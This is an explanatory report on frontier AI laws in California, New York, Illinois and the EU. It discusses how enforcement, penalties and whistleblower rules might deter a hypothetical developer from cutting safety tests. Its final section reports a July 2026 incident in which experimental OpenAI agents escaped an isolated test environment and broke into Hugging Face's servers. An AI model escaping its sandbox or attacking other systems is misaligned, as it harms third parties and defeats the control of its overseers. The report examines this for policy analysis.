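# Enforcement and public pressure in frontier AI law

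## What do frontier AI laws require, and what does enforcing one involve?

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had each passed one, but the United States had no federal equivalent. People disagree about how much effect these laws have. One claim is that a frontier AI law will not change the pace of development unless officials have the power to enforce it and people outside government keep pressing them to use that power.

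Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, came close to this claim in a letter that it and a coalition of other organisations sent to the leaders of the US Senate in September 2026. The signatories argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding standards, and that the government, not the companies, should set them. But the letter is about safety, not pace. A law could make models safer without delaying any of them, so the claim about pace needs its own evidence.

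### Whom the laws cover

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general AI models of its time. In an early white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined it as a highly capable foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. They conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a regulator to apply.

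Legislators settled on a proxy, the amount of computation used in training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The heavier duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figures.

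The EU's main threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can designate smaller models too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites outside estimates from May 2026 that three models were above 10^26 operations and around fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26.

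The central document in these laws is the safety framework, in which a developer describes how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. SB 53 ties the framework to "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading its developer's or user's control. The statute lists ten topics that the framework must cover, but largely lets the company decide what to commit to on each.

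### Four kinds of duty

The duties that a legislature can place on a developer differ a good deal in how far they reach into its plans.

Disclosure is the lightest requirement. The developer has to publish or report something, but it can still decide what to build and when to release it. Under SB 53, for example, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model.

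A required standard of care governs what providers do as well as what they document. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, roughly those with large-scale effects. A provider that described its risks candidly but did nothing about them would be breaking the law.

Under licensing, or approval before release, a developer may not release a model until an authority agrees. No frontier AI law in California, New York, Illinois or the EU requires this. The MONITOR Act, a bill from US Senator Adam Schiff, would require it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

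The last kind is a limit on development itself, which applies before a model is finished. Hashim and his co-authors give the example of the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House of Representatives. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, require developers to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

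Some provisions fall between these kinds. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework, which turns a company's promise into something like a standard of care. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York will forbid large developers to develop or deploy a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence, but the statement must identify the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, and nobody at the state office has to judge whether the model is safe.

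Today's laws mostly require disclosure, with the EU's as the main exception. CSIS found that US state bills tend to lose their most controversial provisions as they move through the legislature, and that they have converged on narrow disclosure requirements. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch". Illinois also requires large developers to hire independent auditors to assess their compliance, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls a first for a US state AI law.

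Proposals from 2023 were more ambitious. Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. They suggested giving a supervisory authority the power to sanction developers, or requiring a licence to deploy frontier models and perhaps to develop them. The group included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, who were not writing in an official capacity.

Half of the main laws were not yet in effect in December 2026. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois's law takes effect on the same day, but its audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers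 reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* at the end of September 2026 that the federal government would stick to self-regulation.

| Law | In force | Enforcing body |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | California attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | New York attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 (audits from 1 January 2028) | Illinois attorney general |
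| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office |

### Five steps from a rule to a changed decision

Larkfield, an invented company, has $2 billion in revenue and a new model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. In its safety framework, Larkfield promises that before releasing any model, it will complete a set of tests of whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. If the model can, Larkfield promises to hold it back until safeguards work. In March, a rival launches a strong product, and Larkfield releases its own model the following week with the tests half done.

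The law can make a difference here only if there is first **a duty clear enough to breach**. Larkfield is in trouble only because its promise was specific. Had its framework promised "appropriate testing", the company could argue that running half the tests was appropriate, and the state would struggle to prove otherwise. A developer that writes its own framework therefore has some reason to write it vaguely. The statute can be vague too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assessed one proposed federal scheme and noted that the scheme's liability rule was a single principle that somebody still had to turn into a workable standard. A compute threshold can also exclude a model that is just as dangerous as those it covers. If Larkfield had reached the same abilities with 9 × 10^25 operations, its model would not be a frontier model under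 California law.

The next step is **detection**. Larkfield will publish a summary of its tests, but it writes that summary itself. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but allows redactions to protect trade secrets and security, so a thin but accurate summary might reveal little. An outsider is more likely to learn about the missing tests from an employee, an auditor who has seen the files, or an official who can demand them. Officials need staff to do this. The proposed federal scheme included a test before release, and the Institute for Security and Technology judged that the test would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with every frontier release.

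If an engineer does tell the California attorney general, **an authority then has to decide to act**. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, so the case goes no further if that office has other priorities or too few people who understand the evidence. The EU deliberately delayed this step for a year. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explained that the duties on general-purpose models already applied, but that the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers throughout that year, and the AI Office still prefers to try such talks first. It is less clear whether the office has the people to go further. Lawfare's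 *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the work.

If the attorney general sues and wins, there has to be **a consequence** that Larkfield cares about, such as losing money, access to a market or the right to keep running the model. If the penalty is less than the early release earned, Larkfield still profits from releasing early, and it will know what penalty to expect next time.

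The final step is **correction**. Larkfield pays, but its model is still on sale and the tests are still half done. To correct the breach, Larkfield would have to finish the tests and, if they went badly, take the model off the market until the safeguards worked. The enforcement section of SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty. The AI Office can also require measures to reduce a risk and can have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. However, there are some breaches that no regulator can correct. If Larkfield had posted the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, a recall would not retrieve the downloaded copies.

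If any one of these steps fails, Larkfield keeps the release date it chose. If each step held four times out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold only about one time in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The steps are not really independent, though. A leaked memo on the front pages makes detection certain and makes it harder for an attorney general to do nothing, which is how campaigners and journalists might be able to help.

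A law can affect what developers do before it has passed through all five steps. The steps describe what happens once a developer has decided to break a rule, and many developers may never do so. Larkfield might finish its tests because its lawyers are cautious, because large customers read the reports, or because its managers believe in the framework. Developers sometimes hold back even when no law requires it. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model publicly because of concern about the model's ability to find security vulnerabilities, and gave it only to a limited set of vetted organisations. CSIS observes that no authority could have compelled that decision and that another company might have decided differently. Both points seem right, and one case is little evidence of how often developers would hold back without enforcement.

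### Who enforces, and when

Enforcement can be public, meaning action by a regulator, an attorney general or a prosecutor, or private, meaning a lawsuit by a person or organisation outside government. The RAISE Act expressly creates no private right to sue over violations, and SB 53 lets only the attorney general seek its penalties. But California does let certain safety employees sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation. If Larkfield fired the engineer who spoke up, she could sue and ask a judge for an order protecting her while the case ran. Her suit would be about how Larkfield treated her. It would not get the tests finished, although it might reveal that some were missing.

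Private suits do not depend on an official's willingness to act, but a plaintiff usually needs to have suffered an injury. Licensing and orders to reduce a risk apply before anyone has been harmed, damages apply afterwards, and penalties can apply at either point. Larkfield broke its framework on the day it released the model, so it could face a penalty even if nobody ever misuses the model. Incident reporting under the state laws mostly follows harm. Of the four events that SB 53 defines as a "critical safety incident", three involve death, injury or other harm that has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

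Rules that apply only after harm occurs can still make companies more careful beforehand, because they expect to pay for the harm they cause. This incentive weakens as the possible harm grows. Larkfield, with $2 billion in revenue, could not pay for a disaster costing many times that, so the threat of liability cannot make its managers take the full cost into account.

### What "slow" could mean

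People who say that a law would or would not slow AI development can have quite different outcomes in mind.

The mildest is later releases. If Larkfield had to wait eight weeks for an official's approval, customers would get the model eight weeks late, but Larkfield's own researchers could spend those weeks using it to build the next one. A delay that the public can see might therefore barely slow the research. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act draft tries to close this gap by having government evaluators test models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally.

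A stronger meaning is slower growth in capability, so that the best model at the end of a year is less advanced than it would otherwise have been. Bounds on capability growth, or on the inputs to development, would aim for this. Slower growth is harder to verify than a release date, because someone has to estimate what the developer would have achieved without the bounds.

The strongest requirement is a halt, in which developers stop training or running some class of model. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stanciuc (2026) reported in September 2026, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that senators did not expect the ban or two other AI bills then before them to advance.

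Even a perfectly enforced disclosure law might not produce any of these outcomes. Larkfield could publish every document on time, follow a framework that commits it to little, and train its next model at full speed. Enforcement can only hold a developer to limits that are already in the statute or the developer's framework. California's legislators wrote that they intended SB 53 to create more transparency, and they wrote of avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier. They did not set out to add such limits, so if development continues at the same pace under SB 53, that does not by itself show that the law has failed at its purpose.

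## When would a penalty change what a developer does?

Where a law or a company's own safety framework sets a limit, a developer in a hurry has to decide whether to respect it. The usual economic account of that decision comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of his 1968 essay. Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice, in which people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this account, offenders can have the same motives as other people and differ only in what they stand to gain and lose.

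For a company that weighs nothing but money, and that neither seeks nor avoids risk, the theory comes down to one comparison. The company breaks a rule when

G > p × F + R

G is the gain from breaking the rule, p is the chance that the company has to pay a fine, and F is the size of the fine. R is everything else the company expects to lose, such as damages in lawsuits and the business of customers who leave. R is not multiplied by p because customers may leave over a leaked memo even if no official acts.

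### A fine against four weeks of delay

Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer that released a model with its tests half done, has grown to $50 billion in annual revenue. Finishing the tests would take four weeks, and Larkfield expects the delay to cost it $200 million. These figures and all the probabilities that follow are hypothetical.

SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which equals about ten minutes of Larkfield's revenue. If the company has a 50% chance of paying the maximum, the expected fine is $500,000. Larkfield would have to commit 400 separate violations, each with the same odds, for the expected fines to match the cost of the delay.

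The EU's maximum fine for large providers of general-purpose models, 3% of annual revenue, would be $1.5 billion. Waiting would then be cheaper if p is above about 13% (200 ÷ 1,500).

| Fine | Chance of paying it | Expected fine | Other losses (R) needed to make waiting as cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% | $0.5 million | $199.5 million |
| $1 million | 100% | $1 million | $199 million |
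| $1.5 billion | 5% | $75 million | $125 million |
| $1.5 billion | 13.3% | $200 million | None |
| $1.5 billion | 50% | $750 million | None |

Even a 13% chance of a fine can be hard to reach, because someone has to discover the missing tests, and the authority then has to act and win. If each of these three steps has even odds, p is 12.5%, and Larkfield would still come out slightly ahead by releasing early. Slow proceedings weaken the fine further. If Larkfield discounts future money at 10% a year, a $1.5 billion fine paid three years later costs it about $1.13 billion today, and the threshold rises to about 18%.

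With the small fine, nearly all of the deterrence has to come from R. R would need to be about $200 million, which is only 0.4% of Larkfield's annual revenue. If the early release became a scandal and one customer in 250 left for a year, Larkfield would have done about as well to wait. A law with a weak fine could therefore still deter a developer if it exposed breaches to people whose business the developer needs.

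### Bigger fines or better odds?

In the inequality, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of paying it. Becker showed that this holds only for people who are neutral about risk. Those who dislike risk respond more to the size of a punishment, and those who like risk respond more to its probability. He cited two studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, including robbery and car theft, in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the size of the punishment. Because the studies covered crimes of this kind, they are weak evidence about boards of directors.

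Raising p, the chance of being caught, requires the government to spend more on investigators and courts, while raising F, the maximum fine, costs almost nothing. If only the product of p and F mattered, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few violators and fine them ruinously. One problem with this policy, which Becker raised, is that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh. A regulator might likewise hesitate to seek a fine that could bankrupt a company over missing paperwork.

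Becker wanted governments to minimise the total loss from offences, from catching offenders and from punishing them, even if that meant some offences were not prevented. The case for a strong penalty therefore depends on whether the rule it enforces is justified. If Larkfield's unfinished tests had almost no chance of finding anything dangerous, spending heavily to enforce them would be a waste, and the delay might be too.

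### How a race raises the gain

The $200 million cost of delay excludes any business won from or lost to competitors. Suppose a rival has a similar model and the same four weeks of tests left, and that a company releasing before the other takes $500 million of business from it. Larkfield is then $700 million better off releasing early, whatever the rival does. It avoids the $200 million cost of delay, and it either wins $500 million of business from the rival, if the rival waits, or avoids losing that much, if the rival releases early. The $1.5 billion fine now deters Larkfield only if p is above about 47%. If being first were worth $1.5 billion instead of $500 million, Larkfield would gain $1.7 billion by releasing early, and even a certain fine would not deter it.

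This can leave both companies worse off. At p = 40%, the expected fine is $600 million, so each company still releases early. Neither takes any customers from the other, and each ends up $400 million worse off than if both had waited. Developers therefore have some reason to want officials to enforce a rule reliably against everyone, even if each would break it when enforcement is patchy.

### Prices, sanctions and halting orders

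If Larkfield sets aside $1 million and releases its model early, it is treating the fine as a price. The legal scholar Robert Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, distinguished a price, which people pay for doing something permitted, from a sanction, which they suffer for doing something forbidden. *Planning Their Way to Poverty* (1985), a set of research summaries in the American Enterprise Institute's journal *Regulation*, describes his argument. Under a price, the cost rises gradually as someone does more of the activity, but under a sanction it jumps as soon as they do something forbidden.

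Cooter thought that this jump makes people respond differently to sanctions than to prices. Most sanctions are more than large enough to deter most people, so moderate changes in their size or frequency make little difference. Where the law draws the line matters more. A small change in a price can have a larger effect, because many people are close to indifferent. On this view, calling a payment a "civil penalty" does not give it the effect of a sanction. A $1 million fine against a $200 million gain produces hardly any jump, at least for a company that cares only about money.

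Where the line falls is a particular problem under SB 53, because the company writes the framework it must follow. A much larger fine for breaking the framework might make Larkfield test more carefully, but it might also make Larkfield promise less in it.

Cooter advised using sanctions where officials know roughly how people should behave but cannot measure the harm in each case, and prices where they can measure the harm but do not know how much of the activity is best. Frontier AI fits neither description well. A price is hard to set because nobody can say with much confidence how much one early release adds to the risk of a catastrophe. But officials may not know how much testing is enough, either, so a sanction is the more natural choice only if somebody can competently decide how much to require.

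A halting order, which tells a company to stop developing, releasing or running a model, reduces G instead of raising F. Suppose that Larkfield releases early, and after one week an authority orders it to take the model off sale until it has finished the tests. The model is then off sale in weeks 2 to 5. If Larkfield had waited, the model would have been off sale in weeks 1 to 4. Larkfield loses four weeks of sales either way, so the order removes most of the gain from releasing early, and the authority does not have to work out how large a fine would be enough. Becker made a similar point about prison, which directly prevents some offences because people cannot commit them while they are inside.

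The order has to come quickly, though. If it comes a year later, Larkfield may already have replaced the model and will not much mind withdrawing it. Larkfield may also keep some of the attention and customers it won in the first week. A halting order also hurts people other than the offender, because it cuts off every hospital or software firm that has come to rely on the model, whereas a fine moves money from the company to the state. Officials who expect complaints from those customers may be slow to issue an order.

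### Companies that comply anyway

This reasoning applies to a company that weighs only money, and many companies do not seem to behave that way. John Braithwaite, a scholar of regulation at the Australian National University, started from the view that most companies obey the law most of the time simply because it is the law. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, he described executives as having both profit-maximising and law-abiding selves, which prevail at different moments. He also reported that most regulators believed companies absorb the values in the law and are open to persuasion. That is evidence of what experienced officials think, but it does not measure why companies comply.

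Becker's theory allows for influences other than punishment through a catch-all variable. He gave the example of greater law-abidingness, perhaps from education, which would reduce offences. But if a developer's staff already care about safety, the question is whether penalties add to that motive or weaken it.

Braithwaite worried that if regulators treat well-meaning managers as cheats, the managers may lose their good will, and whole industries may learn to resist by exploiting loopholes. Punishment is also expensive, and he remarked that a highly punitive mining inspectorate would spend more time in court than in mines. But he thought that when companies were thinking mainly about money, they would exploit a regulator that relied on persuasion alone.

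His answer, which he developed further with Ian Ayres, was an enforcement pyramid. The regulator begins by trying to persuade the company. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil fine, then a criminal penalty. After that it suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes it. Most cases should end at the bottom, where enforcement is cheap, because the company knows what may follow. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator should relent. *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, a later article on how the public reacts to enforcement, called the pyramid arguably the most influential recent model of how to enforce regulation.

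The middle of the pyramid matters as much as the top. Braithwaite pointed out that some agencies have only one effective power, such as taking a television station off the air. That power is so drastic that they can use it only in extraordinary cases, and the companies know this. A frontier AI regulator that could only shut a model down might have the same problem. California has the opposite gap, since SB 53 provides a civil penalty but nothing more severe. The EU's powers range from informal talks to recalling a model, which is much closer to what Braithwaite had in mind.

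Braithwaite and his colleagues sorted 96 Australian regulators by how they enforced the law, and found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. He called them "Benign Big Guns" and suggested that their power made persuasion effective, but acknowledged that his data could not show which regulators achieved their goals. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite, who is not a neutral judge of the approach, lists later studies as evidence that it works.

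Braithwaite thought that regulators must rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This supports using the pyramid for frontier AI, which certainly changes that fast. But climbing the pyramid takes time. If each step took six months, a developer might have replaced the model before the regulator reached the third step. The method also relies on the regulator being able to punish a company that cheats in the next round, which doesn't help if the first breach leads to a catastrophe.

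### A hiring law with almost no enforcement

New York City's Local Law 144 offers some evidence of what happens when p is close to zero. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. Violations carry fines of $500 to $1,500 a day. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection finds violations mainly through complaints, and more than a year after the law took effect it had received none, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

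*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society, tried to measure how many employers complied. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, chosen at random from a list consisting mostly of firms that hire Cornell graduates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked the results and emailed employers to ask whether the students had missed anything. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, about 5% and 3% of the sample.

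The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell a violation from a legitimate exemption. Because of this ambiguity, nobody can use the study to estimate how many more employers would have complied if the fines had been larger.

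The study suggests why an employer might have gained by breaking the law. Publishing a bad audit would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue the employer for discrimination. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the results. In the inequality, G includes the lawsuits an employer avoided by not publishing. The employer could owe the city at most $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day at the top rate. The researchers argued that a discrimination case could cost much more, though the settlement they cited was for $365,000.

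Yet some employers complied when they had little to fear from the city. One published an audit while insisting the law did not cover its tool. Another told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City to comply. The researchers noted that cautious firms may comply with a law that does not apply to them, and that others comply to protect their reputation. So even this law changed some decisions, although the study cannot show how many.

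In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, summarizes the main results. The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same material. Neither count covers employers that published nothing. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the person who answered one call told the caller to complain to the employer.

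The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the violations the auditors had flagged. Sources disagree on whether it could have looked for violations earlier. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it.

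Frontier AI developers are in some ways easier to watch than employers that use hiring software. There are only a few of them, and journalists and researchers read what they publish. A compute threshold also leaves a company less room to exempt itself than a phrase like "substantially assist" does. If a large developer failed to publish a safety framework, people would notice within days, whereas job applicants often don't know that software rejected them.

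It is much harder to tell whether a published document is true or adequate, and here the city's experience is more relevant. The department had the audits and still missed most of the possible problems that the Comptroller's staff found. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "enforcement gap" between what the law requires AI companies to disclose and the means of ensuring that the disclosures are accurate. The paper is about training data, which outsiders can seldom verify by querying the finished model. Safety tests are similar, because using Larkfield's model would not reveal which tests the company had skipped. If penalties and public attention reach only the failures that outsiders can see, a developer under pressure has most reason to cut corners on work that outsiders can't see.

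## What can California and New York compel, and what has happened in practice?

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, while New York's law had still not taken effect by December. Most of the evidence about how a US frontier AI law works in practice therefore comes from California, and much of it comes from a single incident in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company.

### What developers must publish

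A large developer must keep a safety framework on its website and publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Under the statute, as reproduced by AGORA, every frontier developer must include basic facts in this report, such as the model's release date, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, state how much outside evaluators were involved, and describe the other steps the company took to follow its framework. Developers can put this information in a system card, a document that leading developers already tended to publish with a new model, so the report may take them little extra work.

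Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, and giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. A company could therefore train a model and run thousands of copies of it internally for months without having to publish a transparency report.

The framework does have to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of this risk, every three months unless it chooses another "reasonable schedule". These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so an outsider has no easy way to learn whether a developer has sent any.

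### Incident reports and whistleblowers

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is only required to review developers' reports.

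The public will learn little from these reports, which are exempt from the public records law. The office will publish only anonymous, aggregated information about them once a year. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), this will begin in January 2027, when the attorney general will also start publishing a yearly summary of whistleblower disclosures.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer at Larkfield, the invented developer with the half-finished tests, would probably qualify. She can tell the attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or a colleague in a similar role who has the authority to investigate if she has reasonable cause to believe that Larkfield has violated SB 53, or that a catastrophic risk from its work poses a specific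 and substantial danger to the public. Larkfield may not punish her for reporting or enforce a contract that forbids it. As a large developer, it must also offer her an anonymous internal channel and update her every month on what it has done about her report.

If Larkfield fired her and she sued, she would have to show only that her disclosure probably contributed to the decision. Larkfield would then have to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway.

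Most of Larkfield's other staff would have less protection. A product manager who happened to see the test results would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. The new protections do not cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis. The statute also does not list journalists among the people whom an employee may tell. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. "Illusion" seems too strong, since a court can enforce the engineer's rights. But few people have those rights, and their employer can easily identify them, which may discourage them from speaking up.

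### A cap of $1 million

SB 53 sets penalties according to the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for each one. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026) gives the same figure in the codified text. Some accounts describe a second tier of penalties of up to $10 million, but the statute contains no such tier. The Assembly's analysis records that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, so the larger figure probably comes from an earlier draft.

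Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its framework. A developer accused of making a misleading statement has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so because its penalty section covers only large developers.

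The statute doesn't specify how to count violations. If Larkfield skipped 20 promised tests before a release, the state might claim 20 violations and $20 million. Larkfield would presumably reply that it committed only one violation because it made only one release. Even $20 million is only a tenth of the $200 million that Larkfield expected to lose by finishing its tests.

California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, although a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the company's own framework when it released the model GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general has to go to court to recover a penalty, so the public would probably hear of one.

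SB 53 also gives the attorney general no power to inspect a developer. California has to use other laws for that, or for anything else beyond a fine, and it did so before SB 53 was in force. OpenAI began as a charity, and the attorney general supervises charities' assets, so the company had to deal with him when it wanted to restructure. The California Attorney General's Office (2025) announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* that an investigation and negotiations lasting a year and a half had secured concessions, including an assurance that safety would be prioritised. The state had this influence over one company while that company needed something from it, and developers that were never charities wouldn't face the same pressure.

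### How much the frameworks promise

Because SB 53 mostly holds large developers to their own frameworks, its force depends on what those frameworks contain. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%. Most companies had not quantified how much risk they would accept or specified a capability level at which they would pause development.

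The study graded companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, so a low score does not show that a company's models are dangerous. Some companies may do more than they write down. The criteria also reflect the authors' view of good risk management, and companies may have revised their frameworks since SB 53 took effect. But if a framework has no threshold for pausing, the company can't violate SB 53 by failing to pause.

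### New York's version

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She had objected that the bill placed broad duties on developers without enough detail. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring the law close to California's SB 53. Many descriptions of the law predate them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide to the final text, shows that New York adopted California's definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident. New York also copied the duty to publish a framework and comply with it. The two laws differ mainly in their deadlines and in how the states will administer them.

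| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule agreed with the state |
| Body that receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
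| Broad power to write detailed rules | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York's 72-hour deadline starts when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company cannot delay its report by investigating slowly. Larger differences may come from the new office. Its parent department has enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade, and the large developers will pay its running costs. The office can also fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing the disclosure statement that New York requires. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* and a note from another law firm, Davis Polk, both written before the law's final amendments, the attorney general can also sue over missing reports and false statements.

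The power to write rules could be the most important difference between the two states. If developers publish thin summaries of their tests, New York's department could write a rule about what a summary must contain, while California's legislature may have to pass a new bill. Nobody yet knows whether the department will use this power, or how well a financial regulator will judge tests for biological weapons or loss of control.

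Neither New York nor California requires the independent audits that Illinois, the third state with a frontier AI law, has chosen.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. They reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Associated Press) that OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part.

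OpenAI accepts that its agents carried out the attack, but SB 53 did not require the company to report it. State officials said the incident fell short of the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article in the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The statute's definition of a critical safety incident may explain why. Most of it covers death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack is not known to have caused any of these. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. An agent can break into another company without meeting those conditions.

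OpenAI also did not owe the public a transparency report, because it had not deployed the experimental models. Under SB 53, the rules most relevant to the attack were in the section of OpenAI's framework on internal use, which OpenAI had written itself.

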